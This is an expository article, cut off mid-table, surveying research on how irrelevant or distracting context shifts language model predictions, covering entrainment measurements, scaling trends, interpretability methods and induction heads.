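# How irrelevant context changes a language model's answers: evidence from inside the model

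## Irrelevant context and the parts of a model it passes through

A language model takes a text prompt and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The prompt usually contains more than the user's question. Search tools add documents, chat programs add earlier turns of the conversation, and software agents add the output of other programs. Much of this text is irrelevant to the question but can still change the answer, an effect researchers call distraction. Most studies measure distraction by comparing a model's answers with and without the extra text. Fewer studies trace the extra text through the model's internal components. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal parts and computations.

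### One question, five kinds of context

In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) put several short texts before the prompt "The capital of Germany is" and recorded how the logit of the correct continuation, "Berlin", changed. A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next token before it turns the scores into probabilities.

| Kind of context | Text before the question | Change in the logit of "Berlin" |
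|---|---|---|
| Helpful | "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | +4.8 |
| Counterfactual (about Germany itself) | "The capital of Germany is Munich." | −2.6 |
| Related (about another country) | "The capital of France is Paris." | +1.8 |
| Irrelevant, short | "Computers are useful." | −1.1 |
| Irrelevant, longer | "Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently." | −2.3 |
| Random | "Calculator." | −0.2 |

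Helpful context, which some papers call golden context, states or supports the correct answer. Counterfactual context is a false statement. Related context makes the same kind of statement about a different subject. Irrelevant context is a coherent sentence from an unrelated domain, and random context is an arbitrary word or short string. Related, irrelevant and random context are all types of distractor context, which gives no evidence about the answer to the question.

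These figures come from a single question, so they show how large the effects can be, not how large they are on average. The longer sentence about computers lowered the figure for "Berlin" nearly as much as the statement that the capital is Munich. The sentence about France, which also doesn't mention Germany, raised it.

That difference in sign is why "irrelevant" is too coarse a label. A study that averaged the effects of the France sentence and the longer computer sentence would find a mean shift of −0.25 for "Berlin" and might conclude that irrelevant text hardly matters. In work on search-backed systems, a passage usually counts as irrelevant if it lacks the information needed to answer the question. *Llama See, Llama Do* (Niu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) points out how much this definition covers. For the prompt "Greece is located on the continent of", it includes the statements that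 Messi is a football player, that Japan is in Asia and that Greece is in Asia, as well as the nonsense sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". The paper also describes a distractor that corrects an answer. Given "In Argentina, people speak the language of", the model Llama-3.1-8B favoured continuations such as "love" and "football". After a sentence about Russian being the main language of Russia, its top candidates became "Spanish" and "Spain". The added sentence contains nothing about Argentina, but it settles what kind of answer is needed.

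"Counterfactual" can also refer to different kinds of false statement. The one in the table is about Germany, the subject of the question, so a model built to follow its prompt has some reason to answer "Munich". Niu and colleagues used false statements that were irrelevant to the question, such as that Japan is in Africa before a question about Greece.

### How much distraction costs

Jia and Liang showed in 2017 that distracting sentences mislead question-answering systems. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested large language models for the same effect in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*. They took 100 school mathematics problems and added a sentence to each that did not change the answer. One problem is to find Jessica's age, given that she is six years older than Claire and that Claire will be 20 in two years. The added sentence compares the ages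 of Claire's father and Jessica twenty years ago.

With a worked example in the prompt, OpenAI's code-davinci-002 solved 95.0% of the original problems and 72.4% of those altered by adding an irrelevant sentence. Even under the most consistent of the basic prompting methods, it solved only 18% of the problems with every sentence the experimenters tried. Sentences on the problem's topic did more harm than sentences about something else. Telling the model to feel free to ignore irrelevant information raised accuracy on the altered problems from 72.4% to 77.8%. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a more tightly controlled benchmark and found that the distractors impaired both the choice of reasoning steps and the arithmetic.

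By 2026, meaningless text barely changed the average accuracy of some leading models. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, placed 10,000 tokens of made-up words before questions from four benchmarks. Average accuracy changed by at most 0.9 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and 2.1 for GPT-5.4. They then ran each question 20 times without the made-up words and 20 times with them, and found large changes in both directions that did not show in the averages. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, GPT-5.4 lost 26.2 points on the worst-affected tenth of the questions, after a correction for sampling noise. The largest such loss was 53.2 points, for Mistral-Large-3 on graduate-level science questions. As few as ten made-up tokens had a measurable effect. Letting GPT-5.4 reason before answering greatly reduced the effect but did not remove it.

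The made-up words in that experiment share almost nothing with the questions or the answers, so a tendency to copy words from the prompt cannot by itself explain why the answers changed.

Real text placed before hard problems still lowers average accuracy. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) put a long excerpt from Shakespeare's plays before olympiad-level mathematics problems. Accuracy fell from 73.8% to 64.0% for gpt-oss-120b and from 82.8% to 80.3% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview. gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning also shrank to about half its usual length. They read the reasoning of another model, Qwen3-32B, on easier problems and found only brief remarks that the inserted text was irrelevant. A person checking that reasoning would have seen nothing wrong, which is a practical reason to examine the internal computation instead.

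The harm from irrelevant context depends on the kind of distractor and on the task. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini-2.5-Pro on eleven datasets. Its average score fell by 9.0% with a random document in the prompt, by 19.6% with an unrelated chat history, and by 38.3% with text written to look relevant to the question. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) altered the information that software agents receive. Across five models, on tasks from banking, consulting and law, adding irrelevant material did more harm than removing or falsifying information. On a second benchmark, missing information did the most harm.

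Irrelevant context does not always lower accuracy. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), most of the open-weight models kept their accuracy on a four-step deduction when 32 irrelevant rules were added, and several made no errors with 128. However, one 14-billion-parameter reasoning model fell to 65% accuracy with 64 irrelevant rules. Training probably explains part of this variation. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that documents without the answer cut the model's factual scores by 30–40%, and that training on questions with irrelevant context reduced the drop to 10%.

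### From the prompt to the answer

The models in these studies are transformers. A transformer represents the token at each position in the text as a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each containing attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called a feed-forward network). Llama-3.1-8B, which is used throughout this research, has 32 layers with 32 attention heads in each.

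Each component reads the vector at a position and adds its own output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. For one layer, leaving out a rescaling step:

new vector = old vector + outputs of the attention heads + output of the MLP

Because the stream is a sum, researchers can split the final vector into the parts that individual components contributed.

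Attention heads are the only components that move information between positions. A head makes two separable computations. To determine where to read, it computes a query from the vector at the current position and a key from the vector at each position it may read. The match between query and key gives a score, and the head converts the scores into attention weights that sum to 1. To determine what to write, it multiplies the vector at each position *p* by matrices fixed in training and adds up the results according to the weights:

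head output = Σₚ αₚ · W_O W_V xₚ

Here αₚ is the attention weight on position *p*, xₚ is the residual stream at that position, and W_V and W_O are the head's value and output matrices. The weights sum to 1, so any weight on "Computers" leaves less for other positions, perhaps "Germany". A distractor can therefore change the head's output both by adding its own information and by reducing what the head carries over from the question.

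An MLP works on one position at a time. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes MLPs as a kind of memory in which the first half of the layer detects a pattern and the second half writes associated information into the stream. It also recounts an experiment by Meng and colleagues on a prompt that places the Space Needle in Seattle, where early MLPs at the words "Space Needle" retrieved the fact and later attention carried it to the last token.

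The model computes the next token from the final vector at the last position of the prompt ("is" in the Germany example). Whatever the model computes at "Computers" can affect the answer only if attention heads move it to that last position, directly or through other positions. This is why most of the research concentrates on heads.

Every token in the vocabulary has a fixed direction, its unembedding vector, and its logit is the dot product of that direction with the final vector (again ignoring rescaling). The softmax function then converts logits into probabilities that sum to 1:

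P(t) = exp(logit of t) ÷ Σₛ exp(logit of s)

The sum runs over every token *s* in the vocabulary. If all other logits stay the same, lowering the logit of "Berlin" by 2.3 cuts its odds to a tenth, and raising it by 4.8 multiplies them by about 120. But adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a shift in one logit is hard to interpret without comparing it with the others. Researchers therefore often report the difference between two logits, as *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) observes. For distraction, the useful difference is the margin, which is the correct token's logit minus the distractor token's logit.

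Models raise the logits of tokens that have already appeared in the prompt, an effect Niu and colleagues named contextual entrainment. A higher logit for "Computers" lowers the probability of "Berlin", because the probabilities sum to 1. But the logit of "Berlin" also fell in the table, and the higher logit for "Computers" does not explain that. Kukreja and colleagues attribute part of the fall to a small set of attention heads, which they call intrusion heads.

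### Methods for testing a component

In zero ablation, a researcher sets a component's output to zero and runs the model again. If the answer changes, the original run depended on that output, but the change doesn't show what the output was for. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) caution in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that zero is not a neutral value inside a network, and that backup heads sometimes compensate for an ablated head, which makes that head look less important than it was.

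Attention masking stops a head from attending to chosen positions, such as those of an irrelevant sentence, while letting it attend to the rest of the text. This tests whether the head's attention to the masked text matters. The remaining attention weights increase so that they still sum to one, so any improvement may come from removing the distractor, from stronger attention to the question, or from both.

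Activation patching replaces an internal value in one run with the corresponding value from a run on another prompt. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), the experimenter saves a value while the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", inserts it into a run on "The Colosseum is in", and checks whether the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". When the method is used to study distraction, the two prompts are the question alone and the same question with a distractor.

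Patching a value from the bare run into the distracted run tests whether that value is sufficient to restore the answer. Patching from the distracted run into the bare run tests whether the original value was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda show that the two tests can disagree. If an answer needs two attention heads together, restoring only one does not recover the answer, but disturbing either one breaks it. Patching also requires a run on the bare question, and a system in use has only the full prompt.

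Direct logit attribution takes the dot product of a component's output with a token's unembedding vector. The result measures how far the output points toward that token, so the method is a quick way to rank hundreds of heads. It is not a causal test, because it doesn't change anything in the model, and a later layer may cancel the contribution it measures.

Activation steering adds a chosen direction to the residual stream while the model runs. Researchers usually build this direction from the difference between activations under two contrasting conditions (*Negative Before Positive*, 2026). Here, those could be prompts where the model follows the context and prompts where it does not. If adding the direction changes the model's answer, then the direction can control the answer, but the model may not rely on it without steering.

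Researchers have used these methods to study three questions. Can they find the route by which a sentence about computers lowers the score of "Berlin"? Can they monitor that route while the model runs, without also running the bare question for comparison? Can they block it without too much other damage, so that a prompt stating Germany's capital still helps the model answer?

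## Measuring how much a token in the prompt raises its own probability

To measure contextual entrainment, the rise in a token's score that comes from its having appeared earlier in the prompt, researchers run a model on a question *q* alone, run it again with a context *c* in front, and compare the scores of the same token *t* at the last position:

Δℓ(t) = ℓ(t | c, q) − ℓ(t | q)

Here ℓ stands for the logit. If *t* is a word from the context and Δℓ(t) is positive, the token shows entrainment. Some studies compare log-probabilities instead:

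Δ log P(t) = Δℓ(t) − Δ log Z

Z is the denominator of the softmax, and the logarithms are natural. Kukreja and colleagues point out that the two measures can give different results, because a distractor can lower the correct token's probability without changing its logit.

### Short facts with a distractor in front

Niu and colleagues took their questions from LRE, a dataset of facts that each consist of a subject, a relation and an answer, such as Canada, capital and Ottawa. They kept 15 of its 47 relations, dropping some that were too obscure for the models, such as the archenemies of superheroes. For the question "What color are mangoes on the inside? They are", the four kinds of context looked like this:

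- related: "On the inside, bananas are white."
- irrelevant: "The capital of Canada is Ottawa."
- random: "Promotion"
- counterfactual, about another subject: "On the inside, bananas are green."

The correct answer is "orange", and the distractors are "white", "Ottawa", "Promotion" and "green". The experimenters combined questions and contexts in large numbers, up to 100,000 prompts for a relation. They ran GPT-2 XL, two sizes of Llama-2, Llama-3.1-8B, and the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, which has had further training to follow users' requests. For the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the averages without and with the context were:

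| Context | Distractor's logit | Correct token's logit | Distractor's probability | Correct token's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related | 8.94 → 13.02 | 16.72 → 17.47 | 0.005 → 0.03 | 0.39 → 0.47 |
| Irrelevant | 3.05 → 7.96 | 16.68 → 15.45 | 0.00008 → 0.0025 | 0.38 → 0.35 |
| Random | 3.19 → 7.19 | 16.69 → 15.52 | 0.0003 → 0.0035 | 0.38 → 0.34 |

The distractor's logit rose in all five models with all three kinds of context. In Llama-3.1-8B it also rose in every relation, by 0.58 to 6.55. Distractors typically started at probabilities between 0.00001 and 0.001, and irrelevant and random ones became 10 to 100 times as likely. Related distractors started at higher probabilities and became about six times as likely. Niu and colleagues call the effect mechanistic because it occurs even with random words, when neither grammar nor meaning favors repetition.

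Paired t-tests comparing each prompt with its own bare question gave p < 0.0001 for every shift. That threshold is easy to pass with so many prompts, and the prompts reuse the same facts many times, so the size of the shifts is more informative than the p-values.

The correct token's logit behaved less uniformly. On average, it rose with related context and fell with irrelevant and random context, except that in the instruction-tuned model it rose by 0.11 with irrelevant sentences. The effect also varied between relations. In Llama-3.1-8B, related sentences lowered the correct token's logit in six relations, most of all for the constellations that stars belong to. The largest gain was for the languages of countries, the relation in the Argentina example, where the probability of the correct answer rose from 0.23 to 0.56. But irrelevant sentences produced the same rise, while a random word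 lowered the probability to 0.18. For this relation, the improvement may come less from mentioning languages than from having any complete factual sentence in the prompt.

False statements had a stronger effect than true ones. When placed before a question about Greece, "Japan is in Africa" raised the probability of "Africa" more than "Japan is in Asia" raised the probability of "Asia". Niu and colleagues conclude that the effect can occur without meaning, but that meaning changes its size.

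In one of their examples, the sentence "The capital city of Germany is Moscow" comes before a question about the capital of Nigeria. Llama-3.1-8B ranked "Moscow" fourth among the candidates for the next token. It ranked "Berlin" second, 0.86 logits behind the correct answer, even though "Berlin" appears nowhere in the prompt. A sentence promotes words associated with it as well as the words it contains, so Δℓ for a word in the sentence can include the effects of both association and repetition. The random-word condition comes closest to measuring repetition alone.

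### When a hundredfold rise leaves the answer unchanged

The ratio of two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits:

P(t) ÷ P(r) = exp(ℓ(t) − ℓ(r))

If the logit of *t* rises by *d* and the logit of its rival *r* stays the same, the ratio of *t*'s probability to *r*'s grows by a factor of e to the power *d*. A rise of 4.6 multiplies the ratio by about 100.

Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 0.39 and the distractor 0.0001. Raising the distractor's logit by 4.6 makes it 99 times as likely, with a probability of about 0.0099, and lowers the correct answer's probability to 0.386. The model's most likely answer stays the same. The distractor would need a rise of 8.3 logits, a factor of 3,900, to match the correct answer. If the distractor started at 0.005, however, the same rise of 4.6 would take it to about 0.33 and lower the correct answer to 0.26.

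This makes related distractors more dangerous than their smaller rise suggests. "Asia" is already a plausible end to "Greece is located on the continent of", and after "Japan is in Asia", Niu and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B put "Asia" first. A word like "Promotion" has much further to climb. (If a model samples its answers instead of always taking the likeliest token, even a small probability will sometimes produce the distractor.)

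This formula does not work for the averages in the table. The mean logit of irrelevant distractors rose by 4.92, which corresponds to a factor of 137, but their mean probability rose only about thirtyfold. The mean probability depends mostly on a few prompts in which the distractor was already fairly likely, while the mean logit weights every prompt equally.

The margin between the correct token and the distractor avoids some of these difficulties. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, use it because Z is the same for both tokens and cancels out:

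log P(correct) − log P(distractor) = ℓ(correct) − ℓ(distractor)

Their prompts pair a question with a true statement about another subject, as in "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is". Over 19 types of relation, such statements cut Llama-3.1-8B's margin by 3.86 on average. This average covers only the prompts on which the model preferred the correct answer at first and then lost at least 0.5 of its margin, about three quarters of those tested. The average over all prompts would probably be lower. In Niu and colleagues' data, which were not filtered this way, related sentences cut the margin by 3.33, from 7.78 to 4.45. Irrelevant sentences cut it by 6.15, from 13.63 to 7.48, which still left the correct answer further ahead than related sentences did.

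### Entrainment in larger models

Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, repeated the logit measurement on seven Cerebras-GPT models, from 111 million to 13 billion parameters, and six Pythia models, from 410 million to 12 billion. They used the same dataset and over four million prompts. One condition differs from the earlier study in that its false statements are about the subject of the question, as in "The capital of Germany is Munich".

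They fitted a power law to each kind of context, with *N* for the number of parameters and E for the distractor's logit rise:

E(N) = a · Nᵇ

| Context | Rise at 111M (Cerebras-GPT) | Rise at 13B (Cerebras-GPT) | Exponent *b*, Cerebras-GPT | Exponent *b*, Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual (question's own subject) | 9.69 | 2.30 | −0.330 | −0.258 |
| Related | 7.06 | 3.90 | −0.135 | −0.089 |
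| Irrelevant | 3.02 | 4.61 | +0.091 | +0.078 |
| Random | 0.82 | 1.97 | +0.217 | +0.156 |

An exponent of −0.330 means doubling the size of a model cuts the rise by about 20%, and an exponent of +0.217 means doubling it adds about 16%. None of the 95% confidence intervals includes zero, although each is based on only six or seven models. The two Llama-2 models of Niu and colleagues also fit the pattern. From 7 to 13 billion parameters, the rise fell from 4.10 to 3.63 for related distractors, but grew from 3.05 to 3.84 for irrelevant ones and from 1.89 to 3.91 for random ones. Niu and colleagues, however, saw no difference in their findings between smaller and larger models.

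Kukreja, Sah and colleagues explain the split by two tendencies that both strengthen with model size. Models copy from the context, and they filter out claims that conflict with stored knowledge. In their account, the filtering works only on "semantic" contexts, meaning the related and counterfactual ones. That label is doubtful, because their irrelevant sentences include "Copper conducts electricity", which is meaningful and true. The related and counterfactual sentences are alike in making the kind of statement the question asks for.

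False statements raise the false answer's logit less in larger models, also partly because that logit starts higher. Without any context, it rose from 3.65 in the smallest Cerebras-GPT model to 6.19 in the largest. A power law fits the seven values for this condition well (R² of about 0.83), although the paper describes the distractors' logits without context as having no consistent trend with size. With the false statement in the prompt, the logit fell from 13.35 to 8.49. The increase caused by the statement therefore dropped from 9.69 to 2.30, with about a third of that drop due to the higher starting logit and two thirds to the lower logit with the statement present.

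The false statements also unexpectedly raised the correct token's logit, by an average of 3.20 in the smallest Cerebras-GPT model and 1.23 in the largest. A false sentence about a capital still indicates that the answer should be a city, which may raise the logits of all city names. In the Germany example from *The Intrusion Pathway*, a false statement lowered the logit of "Berlin", but that was a single question, and the averages cover many relations.

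The study defines "relative advantage" as the correct token's logit change minus the distractor's, which equals the change in margin. In Cerebras-GPT this quantity is negative for every context and every model size, so the context always helped the distractor more. A power law with a positive constant can't produce negative numbers, so the published exponents must describe the size of the disadvantage. For related context the exponent is −0.51, and the disadvantage shrank from 5.71 to 0.55. For random context it is +0.27, and the disadvantage grew from 0.73 to 2.18. Reading the exponents as describing an advantage would lead to the opposite conclusion in both cases.

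The Pythia figures for this quantity are harder to use because they don't always match the columns they should be derived from. For the 12-billion-parameter model with a false statement, the correct token gained 3.34 and the distractor 2.06, a difference of +1.28, but the table gives −0.77.

The disadvantage can grow with model size without larger models making more mistakes, because their margins are also larger. In Cerebras-GPT, the smallest model's margin over a random word fell from 6.27 without any context to 5.54 with the word in the prompt. The largest model's margin fell further, from 10.42 to 8.24, but was still larger than the smallest model's. The improvement with size was greater for related statements, where the smallest model preferred the distractor by 4.09 logits on average and the largest preferred the correct answer by 4.37.

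### From single words to whole sentences

All of these measurements concern one token after a short factual prompt. *ENTRAP-VL* (2026) offers test items for extending them to models that also take images, but no results yet. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, extended them to whole sentences. They placed a sentence such as "Paris is part of France" before the question "Which country is Tokyo in?" and measured how much more likely the model became to answer with that same sentence. For a context *c* made up of the tokens c₁, c₂ and so on, with |c| tokens in all, the measure is:

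E(c) = (1 ÷ |c|) · Σᵢ [ log P(cᵢ | c, q, c₍<ᵢ₎) − log P(cᵢ | q, c₍<ᵢ₎) ]

Here c₍<ᵢ₎ stands for the tokens of the sentence before position *i*. The experimenters feed the sentence to the model token by token as if it were the answer, record each token's log-probability with and without the context, and average the differences. Averaging keeps long sentences from scoring higher because of their length.

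For Llama-3.1-8B, the mean over 16 relations was 2.11, which makes each token about eight times as likely. These gains multiply across tokens, so a six-token sentence would become roughly 300,000 times as likely, though it may still be improbable.

The sentence measure differs somewhat from the single-token measure averaged over a sentence. Once the model has received "Paris is part of" as the start of its answer, the prompt contains those words twice, and the repetition itself is a cue that "France" comes next. Copying that depends on such a cue is called induction. A random word placed before a question provides no such cue. The sentence measure therefore combines copying with and without the cue, and probably includes a good deal of induction.

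Liu and Chu also let the models answer freely and checked whether the correct answer appeared in the reply. Their study covers 26 models from seven families, of which six took part in this test. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Model | No context | True statement about another subject | False statement about the question's subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, base | 57.0 | 7.6 | 29.3 |
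| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | 80.8 | 74.3 | 69.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 79.4 | 44.7 | 22.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 79.2 | 73.0 | 55.3 |
| Mistral-7B, base | 67.4 | 54.4 | 38.1 |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 80.8 | 81.4 | 64.6 |

False statements reduced accuracy more than true ones in every model except the base version of Gemma-2-9B, which almost stopped giving correct answers after a true statement about something else. Answering "France" to a question about Tokyo follows the prompt if the prompt says "Tokyo is part of France", but is simply a mistake if it says "Paris is part of France".

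Some drops in accuracy on this test have causes other than distraction by wrong content. When the models were given their own earlier answers as context, the instruction-tuned Gemma's accuracy fell from 80.8% to 53.2%, while that of the other five changed by at most four percentage points.

The same study includes opinion questions from the World Values Survey. An opinion about immigrant neighbours might precede a question about the importance of family. The experimenters classified each reply as closer to a supporting or an opposing statement by comparing numerical representations of the texts. Replies that were supportive without context stayed supportive in 82.1% of cases after a supporting opinion and in 73.4% after an opposing one. Opposing replies stayed opposing in only 63.6% of cases, even after an opposing opinion. Some of these changes have little to do with the content of the context,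 since a fifth of the opposing replies also changed sides when the context was the model's own earlier reply.

### The effect of instruction tuning

Instruction tuning reduced the loss of accuracy on factual questions. Averaged over the three kinds of context (true statement, false statement and the model's own answer), the loss fell from 31.9 to 9.5 points in Llama-3.1-8B, from 25.5 to 15.3 in Gemma-2-9B and from 13.5 to 4.5 in Mistral-7B.

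The tuned models made far fewer errors than the base models but were nearly as inclined to repeat the context, so reduced entrainment does not explain the improvement. On the sentence measure of entrainment, Liu and Chu found values of 2.11 for base Llama and 2.14 for tuned Llama, 2.42 and 2.32 for Gemma, and 1.67 and 1.48 for Mistral.

The single-token results of Niu and colleagues suggest that tuning protected Llama-3.1-8B mostly by changing how the context affected the correct token. Irrelevant sentences raised the distractor's logit by similar amounts in the base and tuned versions (4.92 and 4.58). They lowered the correct token's logit by 1.23 in the base version but raised it by 0.11 in the tuned one. Related sentences raised the correct token's logit by 0.75 in the base version and 1.88 in the tuned one. Tuning did not protect against random words, which cut the margin by 5.18 in the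 base version and 5.28 in the tuned one.

A low error rate is poor evidence that a model has stopped copying from its prompt, because a model can show strong entrainment and still rarely give a wrong answer.

### Two trends with size that disagree about false statements

Liu and Chu also tested how their sentence measure changes with size, on 20 models from four families. Their results agree with those of *Better and Worse with Scale* for true statements about another subject and disagree for false statements:

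| | Kukreja, Sah and colleagues | Liu and Chu |
|---|---|---|
| What they score | One token from the context | Every token of the context sentence |
| Unit | Logit | Log-probability, averaged per token |
| Models | Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, 111M to 13B | Llama-2, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Gemma-3, 0.5B to 72B |
| True statement about another subject | Falls with size | Falls with size |
| False statement about the question's subject | Falls steeply | Rises slightly |
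| Text on a different matter | Rises (unrelated facts, random words) | Falls (opinions on another survey question) |

In the survey test, the measure for Qwen3 fell from 3.91 at 0.6 billion parameters to 3.35 at 32 billion. Liu and Chu also scored sentences that did not appear in the prompt, and the context affected these more as model size grew. An opinion in the prompt raised the log-probability of a supportive answer to a different question by 0.06 per token in the smallest Qwen3 model and by 0.27 in the largest. They interpret this to mean that small models mainly repeat the words of the context, while large ones also pick up its topic and style.

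Both studies use false statements about the subject of the question, so their disagreement about false statements cannot come from a difference in what counts as one.

The choice between logits and log-probabilities is a more plausible explanation, because Z may also change with model size. We can test this with the margin, since Z cancels out of it. In Cerebras-GPT, the false answer's gain over the correct answer fell from 6.50 in the smallest model to 1.07 in the largest, a difference of 5.43. The false answer's rise in log-probability could therefore grow with size only if the false statement's effect on the correct answer's log-probability were more than 5.43 higher in the largest model than in the smallest. That is a factor of about 230 in probability, which is implausible for a statement that contradicts the correct answer, so units alone can't account for the fall in Cerebras-GPT.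 In Pythia the corresponding difference is only 1.39, a factor of four, so the units may matter there.

Scoring a whole sentence could well produce a different trend with model size. In "Tokyo is part of France", only the last word is false, but each of the other words counts just as much towards the average. The measure could therefore rise with size even if larger models copied "France" less. The trend also depends on the starting probability, because a log-probability can't go above zero and a word that is already likely has little room to rise. If larger models give "France" a lower probability when the prompt contains only the question, the same final probability will register as greater entrainment.

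The two studies share no model families, so a difference between older and newer models could explain their disagreement. But that difference would have to affect only false statements, since the studies agree on true ones. The disagreement more likely comes from scoring whole sentences in one study and only the last word in the other, though neither study establishes this. Scoring the last word of the false sentences separately in Qwen2.5, or whole sentences in Cerebras-GPT, would test it directly.

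The outputs of these models show only the net effect of their components. A distractor's logit may rise by 2 because some components add 2 and the rest do nothing, or because some add 6 and others subtract 4. Only the second model has a filter on the context, which researchers could study and perhaps strengthen. We can't distinguish these cases from the outputs, or attribute a rise to a particular layer or attention head. The proposal that copying and filtering both grow with model size therefore remains a guess until someone examines the components. Attention heads that copy earlier tokens are the obvious place to begin.

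## Attention heads that copy, and when copying goes wrong

The best-understood copying heads, called induction heads, continue sequences that have already occurred in the text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) examines them in 34 transformers. Later work on distraction builds on this account, and researchers disagree about whether copying from irrelevant text is the same behaviour.

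### Induction, step by step

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, use the example of the bird name "waxwing", split into the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". Suppose the name has occurred once and the text has just reached "w" again:

w ax wing … w

Two heads in different layers work together to predict "ax":

1. At the position of "ax", a head in an earlier layer attends to the position just before it and writes information about "w" into the residual stream. The vector at "ax" now carries both the token itself and the fact that "w" preceded it. This is a previous-token head.
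2. At the second "w", a head in a later layer computes a query that matches positions preceded by "w". The key at "ax" contains that information, so the head attends to "ax".
3. The later head, which is the induction head, writes a vector that raises the logit of "ax".

Once "ax" is in the text, the same steps make "wing" more likely to come next. Olsson and colleagues write the rule as A B … A → B. The rule works for any A and B, so the model doesn't need to have seen the pair in training.

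Induction takes two layers because a head computes its attention score only from the vectors at the two positions it compares. Without the previous-token head, the vector at "ax" would contain no information about "w". One-layer models never formed induction heads in the experiments. Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that each key could include some of the previous position's key. One-layer models then became much better at using earlier text. GPT-2 seems to have a second method, in which an earlier head finds the first "w" and copies its position, and the induction head attends to the next position.

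To identify induction heads, researchers show a model the same sequence of random tokens twice. During the repeat, an induction head must attend to the token that followed the current token the first time (prefix matching), and its output must raise that token's logit (copying). The tokens are random because, on ordinary text, a head could pass the test by attending to any earlier word that would fit well next.

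### How much the rule explains

A model usually predicts the next token better when it has more preceding text. Olsson and colleagues measured this by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token than at the 50th, where loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Early in training, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, this difference grew abruptly from under 0.15 to about 0.4, and induction heads formed in the same period.

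In small models without MLPs, the improvement largely disappeared when the experimenters removed the induction heads, so almost all of it seemed to depend on them. The experimenters did not remove heads from their full-scale models, which had up to 13 billion parameters. The evidence for those models is that the induction heads formed around the same time as the improvement, and another mechanism that formed in the same period could be responsible.

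Even in small models, the exact rule describes only part of what induction heads do. In a replication published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research replaced the attention patterns of heads in two-layer models with idealised ones and compared the change in loss with the change from removing the heads. A pattern that attended only to the previous token recovered 99% of a previous-token head's effect. For an induction head, a pattern that attended to exact matches and to the first token of the text recovered about 65%. Including matches of two tokens in a row recovered another 10%.

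*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* reports another test on a two-layer model, in which a simple account like that of Olsson and colleagues explained 35% of the loss and a slightly more general account explained 89%. The two tests measure different quantities, but in both, the exact rule leaves a substantial part of the behaviour unexplained.

Some of the remainder comes from looser matching. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) examined heads that copy from far back in novels. In about a tenth of cases, these heads correctly selected a different earlier passage than a match on the last few tokens would have. The passage they selected usually shared no preceding token with the current position.

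Induction makes predictions worse when a text stops repeating itself. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, "Mrs" comes before "Dursley" twice and then before "Potter". Olsson and colleagues found that as induction heads formed, the models became worse at predicting "Potter" because they predicted "Dursley" again.

### False labels in worked examples

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, traced a more harmful kind of copying to particular heads. They gave models up to 40 worked examples of a classification task, then a new item to classify. The labels were either all correct or all consistently wrong. In a prompt with wrong labels, for example, every vegetable might be labelled "sport". They tested 11 models on 14 datasets. The models ranged from 410 million to 20 billion parameters and included three instruction-tuned models.

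False labels bear directly on the task, so they are not distractor context. A model that calls a beet a sport is following a consistent pattern in its prompt. Halawi and colleagues considered whether the models had learned a new naming scheme. If they had, arbitrary labels such as "A" and "B" should have produced the same intermediate predictions as "Positive" and "Negative", but they did not.

GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, was 28 percentage points less accurate when given 40 examples with false labels than when given 40 with correct labels. On tasks with more than two labels, it was about twice as likely to choose the false label that the examples implied as it was without examples, so it was reproducing the error rather than choosing at random.

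The experimenters then used a technique called the logit lens, applying the final unembedding step to the residual stream after each layer to see which answer the model would give if it stopped there. Accuracy was similar for correct and false labels in the early layers, then diverged sharply at what they call a critical layer, rising with correct labels and falling with false ones. In GPT-J, this happened between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. With false labels, GPT-J was more accurate on all but one dataset when stopped after layer 16 than when run in full. Llama-2-7B was more accurate on all 14 datasets when stopped after layer 19.

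To find out which components caused the decline, Halawi and colleagues set the outputs of all late attention heads to zero while keeping the late MLPs. This table gives average accuracy, in percent:

| Model | Heads removed after layer | False labels, full model → late heads removed | Correct labels, full model → late heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 30 | 42.0 → 46.1 | 54.2 → 54.1 |
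| GPT-J | 16 | 37.4 → 47.6 | 65.5 → 64.5 |
| GPT-NeoX | 32 | 45.2 → 44.4 | 61.7 → 60.9 |

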